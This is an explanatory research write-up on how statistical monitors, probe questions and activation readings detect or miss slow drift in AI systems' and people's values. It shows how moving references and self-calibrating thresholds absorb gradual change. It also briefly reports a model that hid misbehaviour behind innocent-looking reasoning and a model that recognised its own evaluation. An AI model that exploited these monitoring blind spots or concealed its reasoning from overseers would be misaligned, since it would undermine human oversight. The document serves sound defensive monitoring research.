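Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous in this model. If the agent always chooses the action it judges best but is wrong about what humans want by the same small ε, its worst-case loss is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2, however long it runs.

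These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. The agent in their model also chooses its own modifications, whereas a host in a gradual takeover often has no say in how it is changed. Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody can correct the agent from outside, and they see their result as a further reason to study how people could.

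## What a monitor can detect when change is slow

A host that compares itself with its recent past can miss a large change if it happens slowly. A statistical monitor can too, but we can calculate how much change it will miss. The calculations assume that someone has already turned the host's values into a number, such as a score on a fixed set of questions, and that this number changes when the values do.

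### The cumulative-sum test

The simplest monitors compare each new measurement with a limit and ignore the earlier ones. They miss small changes, because no single measurement looks unusual. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the deviations up instead:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + d(t) − k), starting from S(0) = 0

Here d(t) is the deviation, the measurement at step t minus the reference. The monitor subtracts the allowance k at every step and raises an alarm when the sum S reaches h. While nothing is wrong, the deviations average zero and the allowance pulls the sum down. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't build up a negative total that would hide a later change. Once the deviations average more than k, the sum climbs. A second sum, with the sign of each deviation reversed, detects downward changes.

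Suppose a host's score rises by 0.01 per step without noise, k is 0.25 and h is 5. One monitor's reference is the host's starting score, and the other's is the host's score 20 steps earlier.

| Step | Gap from the start | Sum | Gap from 20 steps ago | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 35 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.45 | 2.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 56 | 0.56 | 4.96 | 0.20 | 0 |
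| 57 | 0.57 | 5.28 (alarm) | 0.20 | 0 |

With the fixed reference, the sum starts to climb after step 25 and reaches the alarm level at step 57. With the moving reference, the gap stays at 0.20, below the allowance, so the sum stays at zero and the monitor has raised no alarm even after 10,000 steps, when the score has risen by 100 points. This monitor will miss any steady drift of up to 0.25/20, or 0.0125 per step. At 0.02 per step, the gap would be 0.40 and the alarm would come at step 50.

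A monitor with a fixed reference also detects slower drift. If the score rises by c per step, the sum starts to climb after about k/c steps. After another m steps it has reached roughly cm²/2, which equals h when m is √(2h/c). By then the host has moved about k + √(2hc). A drift of 0.001 per step therefore takes about 350 steps to trigger the alarm, by which time the host has moved 0.35, compared with 0.57 for the drift of 0.01 per step.

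### What noise does to the test

Both k and h also have to allow for the way real scores vary from one measurement to the next. Users usually set the allowance k to half the smallest shift they want to detect quickly, and h determines the average number of steps between false alarms (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*).

The value of k is half the shift because Page's test compares two hypotheses, that the score has shifted by δ and that it hasn't. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of how much better a measurement fits the shift than no shift is δ(d − δ/2). Page's test drops the constant factor δ and adds up the remaining d − δ/2 terms, so k equals δ/2. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), which applies the test to machine-learning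 data, gives half a standard deviation as a common value for k and four standard deviations for h.

Lowering the alarm level h speeds up detection but makes false alarms more likely. In a simulated example in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500. The rise is invisible on a plot of the data, but the test detects it 60 steps later. Halving h would speed up detection but also cause a false alarm at step 112.

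Small shifts take much longer to detect. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly

ln(1/false-alarm rate) / (δ²/2)

for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. At one false alarm per 1,000 steps, this gives about 14 steps for a shift of one standard deviation and about 1,400 for a shift a tenth as large. As the false-alarm rate approaches zero, no test has a shorter worst-case delay than Page's. But this result assumes an abrupt change from one known pattern of scores to another, and a gradual takeover offers neither an abrupt change nor a known end point. The test may still work well on slow drift, as the noiseless example suggests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

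### References that absorb the change

In quality control, the reference is usually a target or an estimate from an initial set of data. Franck and colleagues point out that machine-learning versions of Page's test mostly use the average of all the data so far, including the newest. If the host in the example drifts from the first step, this average rises half as fast as the score, and the alarm comes at step 96 instead of step 57. A long stable period before the drift would help, because the average would then barely move. If the average gives more weight to recent data, the gap between it and the score can level off, as it did with the reference taken 20 steps back.

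Another family of monitors works by imaginary betting. The monitor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that each new score will rank unusually high or low in a reference pool. It can be set to raise an alarm when it reaches 20 units. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long the monitor runs. Page's test, by contrast, will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

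In the usual version, each new score joins the pool after the monitor has ranked it, so scores from a changed host become part of what the monitor treats as normal. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, note that this impairs detection most when the change comes early, because the changed scores soon make up a large share of the pool. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) gives an example in which a shift early in a model's use reduced its accuracy by more than 10 per cent, but only a small fraction of 50 simulated monitors detected it.

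A fixed pool avoids this contamination, but its limited size means it gives only an approximate picture of what is normal. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, deduct an allowance for this uncertainty from each bet. In the simplest form of their method, with 95 per cent confidence in the reference, the allowance is about 4 percentile points for a pool of 1,000 scores and 14 for a pool of 100. A host whose average score moves from the 50th percentile of the pool to the 53rd would not produce a reliable profit in either case. Kuang and Xia's method makes no such deduction, but they prove that a fixed amount of reference data limits the detection power of every monitor that makes no assumptions about how scores are distributed.

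A long quiet period can also delay detection. Liu and colleagues prove that if a monitor keeps its chance of ever giving a false alarm below a set level, its delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change. The logarithm grows slowly, only doubling between a thousand steps and a million. In their experiments, when shifts came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, their method detected them two to five times faster than earlier betting methods. But their analysis, like Page's theorem, concerns abrupt shifts.

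A fixed reference also goes out of date when normal conditions change. *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?* (2026) shows this in simulated receivers that look for unauthorised radio transmitters. A receiver can avoid learning an intruder's signal as background by freezing its background model whenever something looks suspicious. But the real background keeps drifting, so the frozen model becomes less accurate. A version that also estimated the speed of the drift recovered much better. When the intruder's signal rose gradually, however, it stayed below the freezing thresholds in every run, and every receiver learned it as background.

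### Monitors that adjust their own threshold

A self-calibrating monitor keeps its alarm rate at a chosen level by moving its threshold. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, studies a simple version. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds a threshold q, and then updates the threshold:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + η(e(t) − α)

Here e(t) is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 if there wasn't, α is the target alarm rate, and η is the adjustment speed. With α at 10 per cent and η at 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet step lowers it by 0.005. One alarm and nine quiet steps cancel out, so the threshold has no net change when alarms occur at the target rate.

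Adding up the updates over T steps gives

q(T + 1) − q(1) = η × (number of alarms − αT)

and dividing by ηT and rearranging gives

alarm rate = α + [q(T + 1) − q(1)] / (ηT)

If the threshold stays within a limited range, the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the alarm rate approaches the target. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced a closely related rule and proved that the rule's long-run error rate approaches its target for any sequence of data. This is useful for controlling false alarms, but an alarm rate on target is no evidence that the host is unchanged, because the rate returns to the target after any change that eventually stops.

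Now suppose the host's score keeps rising by c per step, plus random noise. To keep up, the threshold also has to rise by c per step on average, so [q(T + 1) − q(1)]/T approaches c. The alarm rate therefore approaches

α + c/η

With c at 0.001, the alarm rate is 0.10 + 0.001/0.05, or 12 per cent. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the host has moved by 1 standard deviation after 1,000 steps and by 100 after 100,000 steps, but the alarm rate is still 12 per cent because it depends on how fast the host is moving, not on how far it has moved. Atarmla measured 12.00 per cent in simulations.

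Very fast drift does raise the alarm rate. The threshold can rise by at most 0.045 per step, and it rises that fast only if every step produces an alarm. If the host drifts faster than that, the threshold falls behind and the alarm rate approaches 100 per cent.

A sudden change produces a burst of extra alarms that ends when the threshold catches up. Each alarm that replaces a quiet step leaves the threshold 0.05 standard deviations higher, so a jump of 2 standard deviations produces 40 extra alarms. A gradual rise to the same height also produces 40, but at 0.001 standard deviations per step they are spread over 2,000 steps, among about 200 ordinary alarms. In one of Atarmla's simulations, a sudden jump of 4 standard deviations raised the recent alarm rate to 26 per cent, while a gradual rise of 8 standard deviations never raised it above 14 per cent.

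The threshold rises along with the host, so its past values show the change. After 10,000 steps at 0.001 standard deviations per step, it is about 10 higher. Saving the threshold every week and comparing it with the first saved value restores a fixed reference and takes the operator very little effort.

### Watching the alarm rate

An operator could also run a second test to check whether the alarm rate is 12 per cent rather than 10. How long this takes depends on how much the rate varies by chance when nothing is wrong.

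The usual calculation, the *binomial* calibration, treats alarms as independent events. Over a window of L steps, the standard deviation of the alarm rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/L), or 0.3/√L. The 2-point rise equals three standard deviations when 0.9/√L = 0.02, so L is 45², or 2,025 steps.

But alarms from a self-calibrating monitor aren't independent. Each one raises the threshold and makes the next a little less likely, so they are spaced more evenly than coin tosses. The number of alarms above or below the target in any window equals the change in the threshold divided by η. When nothing is wrong the threshold stays near one level, and this number can't keep growing with the window. Atarmla calculates its standard deviation for long windows as

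√(α(1 − α)/(ηφ))

where φ is the height of the noise's probability curve at the threshold's normal level. For Gaussian noise and a 10 per cent target, φ is about 0.175, which gives √(0.09/0.00877), or about 3.2 alarms. Three standard deviations are about 9.6 alarms. A drift that adds 0.02 alarms per step adds 9.6 in about 480 steps.

The correct calibration therefore needs 480 steps of data, less than a quarter of the 2,025 that the binomial calibration needs. The host has moved by about 0.5 standard deviations after 480 steps and by 2 after 2,025. If the drift is half as fast, the correct calibration needs twice as many steps (960), but the binomial calibration needs four times as many (8,100).

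At exactly these window lengths, the average rise only just reaches the alarm line, so a single window would miss it about half the time. In practice, a test that keeps checking overlapping windows gets many chances. Atarmla ran both calibrations with 800-step windows on the same simulated streams of 60,000 steps. Neither gave a false alarm in 40 runs without drift, and their detection rates with drift were:

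| Rise in alarm rate | Binomial calibration | Correct calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | 0% | 100% |
| 1.6 points | 12% | 100% |
| 2.0 points | 97% | 100% |
| 3.2 points | 100% | 100% |

The correct calibration used a stricter criterion, five standard deviations instead of three, and still detected more.

### Why some drift is undetectable

An alarm rate of 12 per cent shows that the scores are drifting, but not whether the drift is harmful. Operators choose self-calibrating monitors because some drift is harmless. Suppose an operator requires a false-alarm chance of at most 5 per cent for any harmless drift of up to v per step. Atarmla proves that no monitor meeting this requirement can reliably detect harmful drift of up to 2v per step.

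The proof compares two situations. Let v be 1 point a month.

1. In the first situation, harmless drift raises the host's score by 1 point a month, and there is no harmful drift. The operator's requirement limits the chance of an alarm to 5 per cent.
2. In the second, a harmful process pushes the score up by 2 points a month while harmless drift pulls it down by 1.
3. The score rises by 1 point a month in both situations, with the same kind of noise, so any series of measurements is equally likely in either.
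4. The monitor has nothing but the measurements to go on. Its chance of raising an alarm is therefore the same in both situations, and is at most 5 per cent in the second as well.

The same argument applies to any harmful drift θ that starts at zero and moves by at most 2v per step. Both θ/2 and −θ/2 then move slowly enough to count as harmless. If the harmful drift is θ and the harmless drift is −θ/2, the score moves by θ/2 in total. Harmless drift alone could produce the same movement, so the monitor has to tolerate it, and more data or a better test would not help.

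The figure of 2v is a worst case, since it applies only when harmless drift moves the score in the opposite direction. Without harmless drift, a harmful drift of 1.5 points a month raises the score faster than any drift the monitor has to tolerate, so a good monitor might detect it. Harmful drift of up to 1 point a month is undetectable even then, because it looks exactly like drift the operator has agreed to accept. Atarmla also says that a monitor could do better on average if it were given information about which harmless drifts were likely.

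Drift faster than 2v can also go undetected. With Gaussian noise, the chance of an alarm depends on how far the score's path lies from the nearest path the monitor has to tolerate. Suppose the two paths differ by 0.1 standard deviations at each of 100 steps. The distance between them, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is then 1 standard deviation. According to Atarmla's formula, any monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm limit can detect such a path at most about 43 per cent of the time.

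This is consistent with the alarm at step 57. Page's test with a fixed reference doesn't meet the operator's requirement, because any harmless drift that continues for long enough will set it off. It would therefore raise an alarm in both of the proof's situations, and somebody would then have to find out whether the drift was harmless.

The operator could limit the total size of harmless drift as well as its speed. Suppose harmless drift never moves the score more than 10 points from where it began. If harmful drift adds more than 20 points, the total change must exceed 10 even if harmless drift moves the score 10 points the other way, and harmless drift alone could not explain that. A fixed reference would then reveal the change, given enough measurements to average out the noise. However, the limit is hard to know. The theorem also doesn't apply if the monitor measures something else about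 the host that harmless change doesn't affect.

Sometimes nobody has decided what v should be. If an operator treats any alarm rate within 2 points of the target as normal, a monitor with η at 0.05 accepts steady drift of up to 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001 per step. If every later check also has to treat such drift as normal, harmful drift of up to 0.002 per step can go undetected. Lowering η to 0.01 would cut both speeds to a fifth, but a legitimate jump of 2 standard deviations, such as when an agent gets a new kind of task, would then cause 200 extra alarms instead of 40.

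### Simulated robots with faulty sensors

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested how well monitors detect slow drift in four simulated robots. Hong's study and Atarmla's are both single-author preprints, and neither measures values. Atarmla's scores are random numbers with a drift added, and Hong's are errors in predicting a robot's sensor readings. The proof about undetectable drift is short enough to check, but Hong's results depend more on the set-up.

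Each robot had learned to move by reinforcement learning. A separate neural network, called a *world model*, predicted the robot's next sensor readings from its current readings and its action. The monitors tracked the squared error of these predictions. Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps, and after the first 300, Hong added a growing error to the robot's velocity readings. Hong did 80 runs for each combination of robot, monitor and drift speed.

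The share of runs with an alarm rose abruptly from almost none to almost all as the drift got faster. The table gives the range of speeds at which this happened across different settings of one kind of monitor, and how large the added error would be after 700 steps at those speeds.

| Robot | Threshold speed per step | Added error after 700 steps |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0003 to 0.004 | 0.21 to 2.8 |
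| Hopper | 0.007 to 0.012 | 4.9 to 8.4 |
| Walker2d | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.21 to 2.1 |
| Ant | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.07 to 0.7 |

The size of the world model hardly affected the thresholds. Hong concludes that drift below the threshold is absorbed as normal variation, and Atarmla cites the result as what we would expect from the mathematics of self-calibration. But Hong's monitors compare the prediction error with a fixed baseline from before the drift, so slower drift may have gone undetected just because the run ended before it had grown large enough. Hong didn't test this by varying the length of the runs. If time was the limit, runs ten times longer should produce alarms at much lower speeds.

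Hopper, a one-legged robot, often fell before any monitor raised an alarm. When the added error grew by 0.05 per step, the robot fell after 25 steps on average and no monitor raised an alarm. Hong estimates that the monitors needed about 50 steps of data after the drift began. Hopper is an unusually fragile case, since it also fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift. Still, a person whose values are changing could do something irreversible, such as giving away her savings, before a monitor has enough data to detect the change.

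Hong reports that Page's test gave false alarms more than 95 per cent of the time when there was no drift, and calls it fundamentally unsuited to this kind of signal. Hong doesn't say in the preprint how k and h were set, and the false-alarm rate depends on both. The result does show that settings chosen for independent, stable noise can fail badly when the errors vary in other ways, as a language model's answers probably do.

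### Is periodic drift invisible?

Hong claims that no monitor can detect drift that swings back and forth. In these runs, the error added to the velocity readings followed a wave that repeated every 100 steps. The monitors reportedly raised no alarms, even at the highest intensity.

The comparison with steady drift is uneven, because the intensity ε means something different in each case. After t steps, the two kinds of drift are

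steady: ε × t

periodic: ε × sin(2π × 0.01 × t)

Over 700 steps, the steady drift grows to 700ε, while the periodic drift never exceeds ε. Hong illustrates the difference with HalfCheetah at an intensity of 0.01, where steady drift made the prediction-error signal about 200 times as strong as normal and periodic drift left it roughly unchanged. But the steady drift had reached 7 by the end of the run, while the periodic drift never exceeded 0.01, an error so small that it would be hard to detect whatever its shape.

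The size of the periodic drift doesn't fully explain why the monitors missed it. At the highest intensity, 0.5, it was larger than the 0.21 that steady drift reaches at HalfCheetah's lowest threshold, so the more sensitive monitors should perhaps have detected it. Hong suggests that the upward and downward swings cancel out, but this is doubtful because the monitors use the squared prediction error, which counts swings in either direction as positive.

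The reported zeros are also hard to reconcile with another of Hong's results. On Walker2d, the monitors gave false alarms in 12 to 44 per cent of runs with almost no drift, so they should have raised some alarms under periodic drift by chance. A fairer test would match the two kinds of drift by their largest or average size and report false alarms alongside detections. Even if periodic drift were undetectable, it would be a poor model of gradual takeover, because it returns the host to its starting point every 100 steps.

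## Monitoring AI systems and people in practice

Using a statistical test on a real host requires first turning the host's values into a score. For AI systems, researchers have tried asking fixed questions, scoring whole conversations and reading the activity inside the model. Nobody can store an earlier copy of a person, so monitoring people relies on written records, other people's memories and comparisons between groups.

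### Asking the same questions again

Anyone who has kept a frozen copy of a model can ask it and the current version the same questions and compare their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* tests a close variant of this method on small open models. Its main test uses six wordings of each of 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than its task needs. A second model labels each answer as aligned or not aligned, and drift is the difference in the share of aligned answers.

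In the study, one copy of the model was trained on harmful medical advice, and a reference copy was trained on correct advice about the same questions. Both copies had the same amount of training, so a difference between them should come from the harmful content.

Every model also answered every question twice, and the two sets of answers from the same unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The smallest detectable drift, defined as one the study would detect 80 per cent of the time, is 2.8 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference). That was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for models that answered immediately. Halving this threshold would take four times as many questions. A better judge would hardly help, because most of the noise came from the models' own randomness.

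Measuring rare behaviour takes far more data. A study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent.

Test results also depend on whether the model's reasoning is on, because reasoning can hide drift. When three quarters of the training advice was harmful, Qwen would have passed a monitor that tested it only with reasoning on.

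Outsiders usually can't get a frozen copy of a commercial model, but they can keep its old answers. The same paper describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name hadn't changed.

Questions can also disturb an agent that is in the middle of a task. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, avoid this by copying the agent's context, asking a question in the copy and then discarding it. Their 25 questions cover matters such as the model's identity and preferences. The reference is the same model after an equally long stretch of meaningless filler. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it keeps to the manner of a standard assistant, and

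drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

On one coding session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.3. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 stayed close to zero. All 23 models continued a record that a Claude model had written, so for most of them the gap partly reflects another model's style.

The gap also fits gradual takeover poorly, because it was often there at the earliest point measured and didn't keep growing, and an unrelated session produced a similar one. Its size also depended on the judge model. Over 57 sessions, the main judge's scores gave an average gap of 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5, but scores from five judge models differed even on the gap's direction. The change itself may be harmless. For example, a model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, then name Python as its favourite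 language after a long session.

Sometimes the test itself produces the drift. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) questioned a long-running agent called Ada after filling its context with text. Ada's answers seemed to lose some of their variety when the text was one bureaucratic passage repeated, but Tanner found no measurable change with varied text up to 150,000 tokens.

A model may also recognise that someone is testing it. Two judge models rated the questions in *A Calibrated Instrument* 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. Answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others, which is mildly reassuring. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

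Fixed questions become less useful once developers train models to do well on them. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose a dated behavioural profile for each version of a model, and want testers to keep generating new questions for it. Answers to new questions normally can't be compared with old answers, but testers can also put the new questions to a frozen copy of the earlier model.

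### Scoring whole conversations

Other monitors score the conversation the agent is already having. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* proposes the Intent Drift Score, which measures how far a long dialogue has moved from what the user wanted. The score combines signals about meaning, structure and timing, and can be updated as the conversation goes on. The paper reports that the score has a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings and detects drift earlier than standard measures of word overlap.

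The score is designed never to fall as the conversation gets longer, so an agent that goes astray and then corrects itself keeps its high score. This is suitable for an alarm but makes it hard to tell whether a correction worked.

Users also change their minds, so their first request can be the wrong reference for a monitor. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), models scored 0.778 on a set of tasks when they received the final request in a single message, 0.734 when the same request came first and several messages then confirmed it, and 0.469 when the user reached it by changing earlier requests. Conversation length explains little of that last drop, so the models were mostly failing to track the user's changes. A monitor that checked only against the first request would pass an agent that missed those changes and flag one that followed them correctly.

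*SPASM* (2026) combines a conversation score with fixed questions. As a simulated character talks, the researchers repeatedly ask about its concerns, emotions and motivations. A program converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The drift at turn t is

Drift(t) = cosine distance between the embeddings of the answer at turn t and the first answer

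The cosine distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. Each later answer is compared with the first, so slow changes can add up. But we can't tell from the distance what changed, and rephrasing the same motive may increase it as much as a small change of motive would.

Scores that combine many measurements can miss drift. The *Agent Stability Index* in *Agent Drift* (2026) has 12 parts, including how consistently an agent answers equivalent questions and which tools it chooses. Some parts compare one recent period with another, so, like any monitor with a moving reference, they can miss steady drift. Averaging can also hide a change in a single part. In a preliminary run for *A Calibrated Instrument*, aligned answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points, but the overall score for seven traits did not change. In an index of 12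 equally weighted parts, an 18-point fall in one part lowers the total by only 1.5 points.

*Drift No More?* (2025) measures how differently a model and a reference model would continue the same conversation. The difference levelled off over successive turns. This is evidence that drift doesn't always worsen as conversations get longer, though a stable difference could still be too large.

A badly chosen threshold can make a monitoring score useless. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose comparing the embeddings of an agent's written reasoning with those of at least 500 approved examples. In their simulation, one common way of setting the threshold falsely flagged about 90 per cent of the normal agents in the highest risk class, because the threshold was set with one sample size and used with another. Matching the sample sizes removed the problem. Written reasoning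 is also unreliable to monitor. In a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, described in *A Calibrated Instrument*, a model that was penalised in training whenever a monitor caught it misbehaving learned to keep misbehaving while writing innocent-looking reasoning.

### Directions inside the model

A monitor with access to a model's activations can look for change there. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, represents a character trait such as flattery as a direction in those activations. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how to compute it:

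1. A language model writes pairs of instructions. One of each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it.
2. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of instruction. The researchers record its activations at one layer and average them over each answer.
3. They subtract one overall average from the other:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

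To measure the trait later, the monitor calculates how far a new activation h lies along v:

reading = (h · v) / |v|

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Flattering answers average (5, 2) and plain answers average (2, −2), so the difference v is (3, 4), which has length 5. The average flattering answer then scores (15 + 8)/5, or 4.6, and the average plain one scores (6 − 8)/5, or −0.4. A new activation of (4, 1) scores 3.2, which is 72 per cent of the way from the plain average to the flattering one. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

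The monitor can take this reading after the model processes a message and before it writes a reply, so it can raise an alarm before the user sees anything. Developers can also use the direction to find training examples that are likely to change the model's character.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents the whole assistant persona in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and answered 240 questions under each of five instructions per character. Another model checked whether each answer was in character. The researchers then subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for the model's ordinary answers. The difference is the *Assistant Axis*, and a high reading on it means that the model is close to its usual assistant persona.

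They next ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, and repeated this with three other models playing the user. Coding and writing conversations kept the models near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three models well away from it. The models moved furthest after messages that pressed them to reflect on their own nature, asked what their experience was like, requested a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept them near the assistant end.

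In a separate test, the models first played a character and then received a harmful request. Low readings during the role-play, meaning those far from the assistant end, were correlated with more harmful answers afterwards. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so the reading accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Readings near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful answers. But a low reading can also be harmless. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gives more harmful answers.

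The main weakness for detecting gradual takeover is that the axis reading depends mostly on the user's latest message. The content of that message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how much the reading changed from the previous answer. In one conversation, a model that had been playing a criminal returned to the assistant range after a few ordinary how-to questions. The axis therefore seems to measure the model's current persona better than any lasting change in its values. The study also used simulated users, and it tested no leading models or models that reason before answering.

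Changes in the weights last longer, and readings from inside the model can reveal some that do not show in its answers. *A Calibrated Instrument* took such readings from the Qwen models it had trained on medical advice. The last column shows the shift in a power-seeking reading as a percentage of the shift when all the advice was harmful.

| Harmful share of training advice | Change in aligned answers, with reasoning | Change in aligned answers, without reasoning | Internal power-seeking reading |
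|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |

The reading rose steadily while the model's answers after reasoning hardly changed. But training on correct advice, which did not make the model's behaviour less aligned, moved the reading about twice as far as the harmful content added afterwards. Attributing a change to harmful content therefore again requires comparing the model with a copy given matched harmless training.

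The method behind these readings, from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), tracks several traits throughout training. It distinguished harmful from harmless training almost perfectly, including on three datasets that its designers hadn't used to build it. However, *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that it detected drift at about the same time as the model's answers became measurably worse, so it gave little advance warning.

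Monitoring a single direction in a model's activations may work for one kind of training and fail for another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a model on insecure computer code. The model's activations moved along a known "misaligned persona" direction when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights on the same data. A monitor that watched only that direction could therefore have missed the effect of full training.

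### Records, relatives and comparison groups

For a person, the nearest thing to a frozen copy is a dated statement of what she values. In earlier experiments, people's standards for words such as "unethical" followed their recent experience, so the statement should contain concrete cases as well as principles. "I value honesty" will probably sound right to her in any year, so it is easier to compare her answers over time if she records whether she would tell a buyer about a fault in her car. She should also record her reasons.

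Someone who plans to use a chatbot heavily could first answer the same questions about her values twice, two weeks apart. If her answers differ by 4 points on average when nothing has happened, a difference of 5 points a year later is weak evidence that her values have changed. She should keep her answers somewhere the chatbot can't edit them.

Few people will write such a statement, and fewer will reread it. Relatives and colleagues can notice a change without any preparation, and they see things a questionnaire leaves out, such as whether a woman still phones her brother. But they compare her with their memory of her, which also changes. A husband who sees her every day may adapt to each small change, while a friend who returns after a year abroad remembers her as she was before the changes began. The friend knows less about her life, though, and may mistake an ordinary change for an alarming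 one.

A process that takes over a host can also remove the people who might notice. The religious group in the earlier example warned its recruit about friends who wouldn't understand. If someone has stopped seeing most of the people who knew her, that is a reason to look more closely, even if her opinions seem unchanged.

Comparison groups help separate a chatbot's influence from everything else that affects people's values over a year. Suppose heavy users' answers to a set of questions about values move by 12 points on average, and light users' answers move by 8. The 4-point difference is a first estimate of the effect of heavier use. But heavy users chose how much to use the chatbot, so something else may explain the difference. A company could reduce this problem by introducing a feature to randomly chosen users some months before the rest. Light users may also pick up the chatbot's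 influence from friends. If 3 of their 8 points came this way, the estimate should be 7.

### What a provider could see

A chatbot company has records, unavailable to a user's relatives, of how often the user talks to the chatbot, what she asks it to decide and whether she mentions other people less than before. Sharma and colleagues showed that a language model can rate such material on a very large scale, but a company would have to follow each user over time to detect slow change.

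Companies can also monitor the model's side of the conversation. Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, suggest that readings along the Assistant Axis could show in real time whether a deployed model is leaving its intended persona. They present this as future work and do not report that any product uses it. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no published independent test of whether a provider can detect gradual changes in its users' values.

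Such a test would have to deal with users who change for their own reasons. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) presents a benchmark called PERSIST, which first establishes what a user is like and then checks whether an assistant keeps an accurate picture of that user during ambiguous or conflicting conversations. The benchmark does not try to determine when a real user has genuinely changed a long-term preference.

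Monitoring people for slow changes in their values would considerably reduce their privacy. A company would have to link a person's conversations over months or years and keep a record of what she values. That record would also help anyone who wanted to influence her. Williams and colleagues' models could identify exploitable users from background descriptions alone, and a detailed history of someone's values would presumably make that easier.

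A less intrusive monitor could run on the user's own device. It would store her original answers, ask her the questions again every few months and show the comparison only to her. The company would learn nothing about her values, but nobody else would be alerted, and she would have to read the result early enough to object to the change. She could set the monitor in advance to alert a friend if the difference became very large.

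### Conversion and dissent

Many people change their religion or politics without anybody taking over their values. Suppose that in one year 50 of 1,000 users change their values greatly for ordinary reasons and one does so through a takeover. A perfect detector of large changes would flag all 51, though only one was taken over. Better measurement wouldn't help, because the detector already measures the changes correctly.

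If the monitor's operator treats each alarm as a symptom of illness, a convert will have to prove that she is well. Political dissidents face the same risk, and Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed some as mentally ill and had them confined to hospitals. An employer or a government could similarly misuse a drift score, especially if it chose the reference against which drift is measured. The score would then flag people who moved away from the official opinion but might miss those who moved towards it.

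The threshold for an alarm should be the same whichever way a person's values shift, and that person should see the alarm before anyone else does. A reviewer can then ask how the shift happened, for instance whether the person has hidden her chatbot use from people she used to confide in.

Monitors for AI systems have a milder version of the problem. Ding and colleagues' judge gives a model a lower score for stating a preference, and the Assistant Axis measures distance from the persona that the developer trained. Both can flag a departure from the expected manner even when it is harmless or an improvement.

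### Keeping the monitor independent

A monitor can miss a change in a model if the monitor has changed in the same way. Suppose the true share of a model's aligned answers falls from 90 to 80 per cent over a year. If the operator has also updated the judge model, and the new judge wrongly passes an extra 10 per cent of all answers, the measured share is still 90 per cent. The operator can avoid this by keeping the old answers and having the same judge score the old and new ones.

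*A Calibrated Instrument* argues that even a biased judge can detect drift, because a constant bias affects both scores equally and cancels out when they are compared. But the judge will miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots, and a judge trained on the same data as the host is more likely to share the host's blind spots. In their main analysis of the 57 sessions, Ding and colleagues used one Claude model to judge another, and only a check with judges from several model families revealed how much the result depended on the choice of judge.

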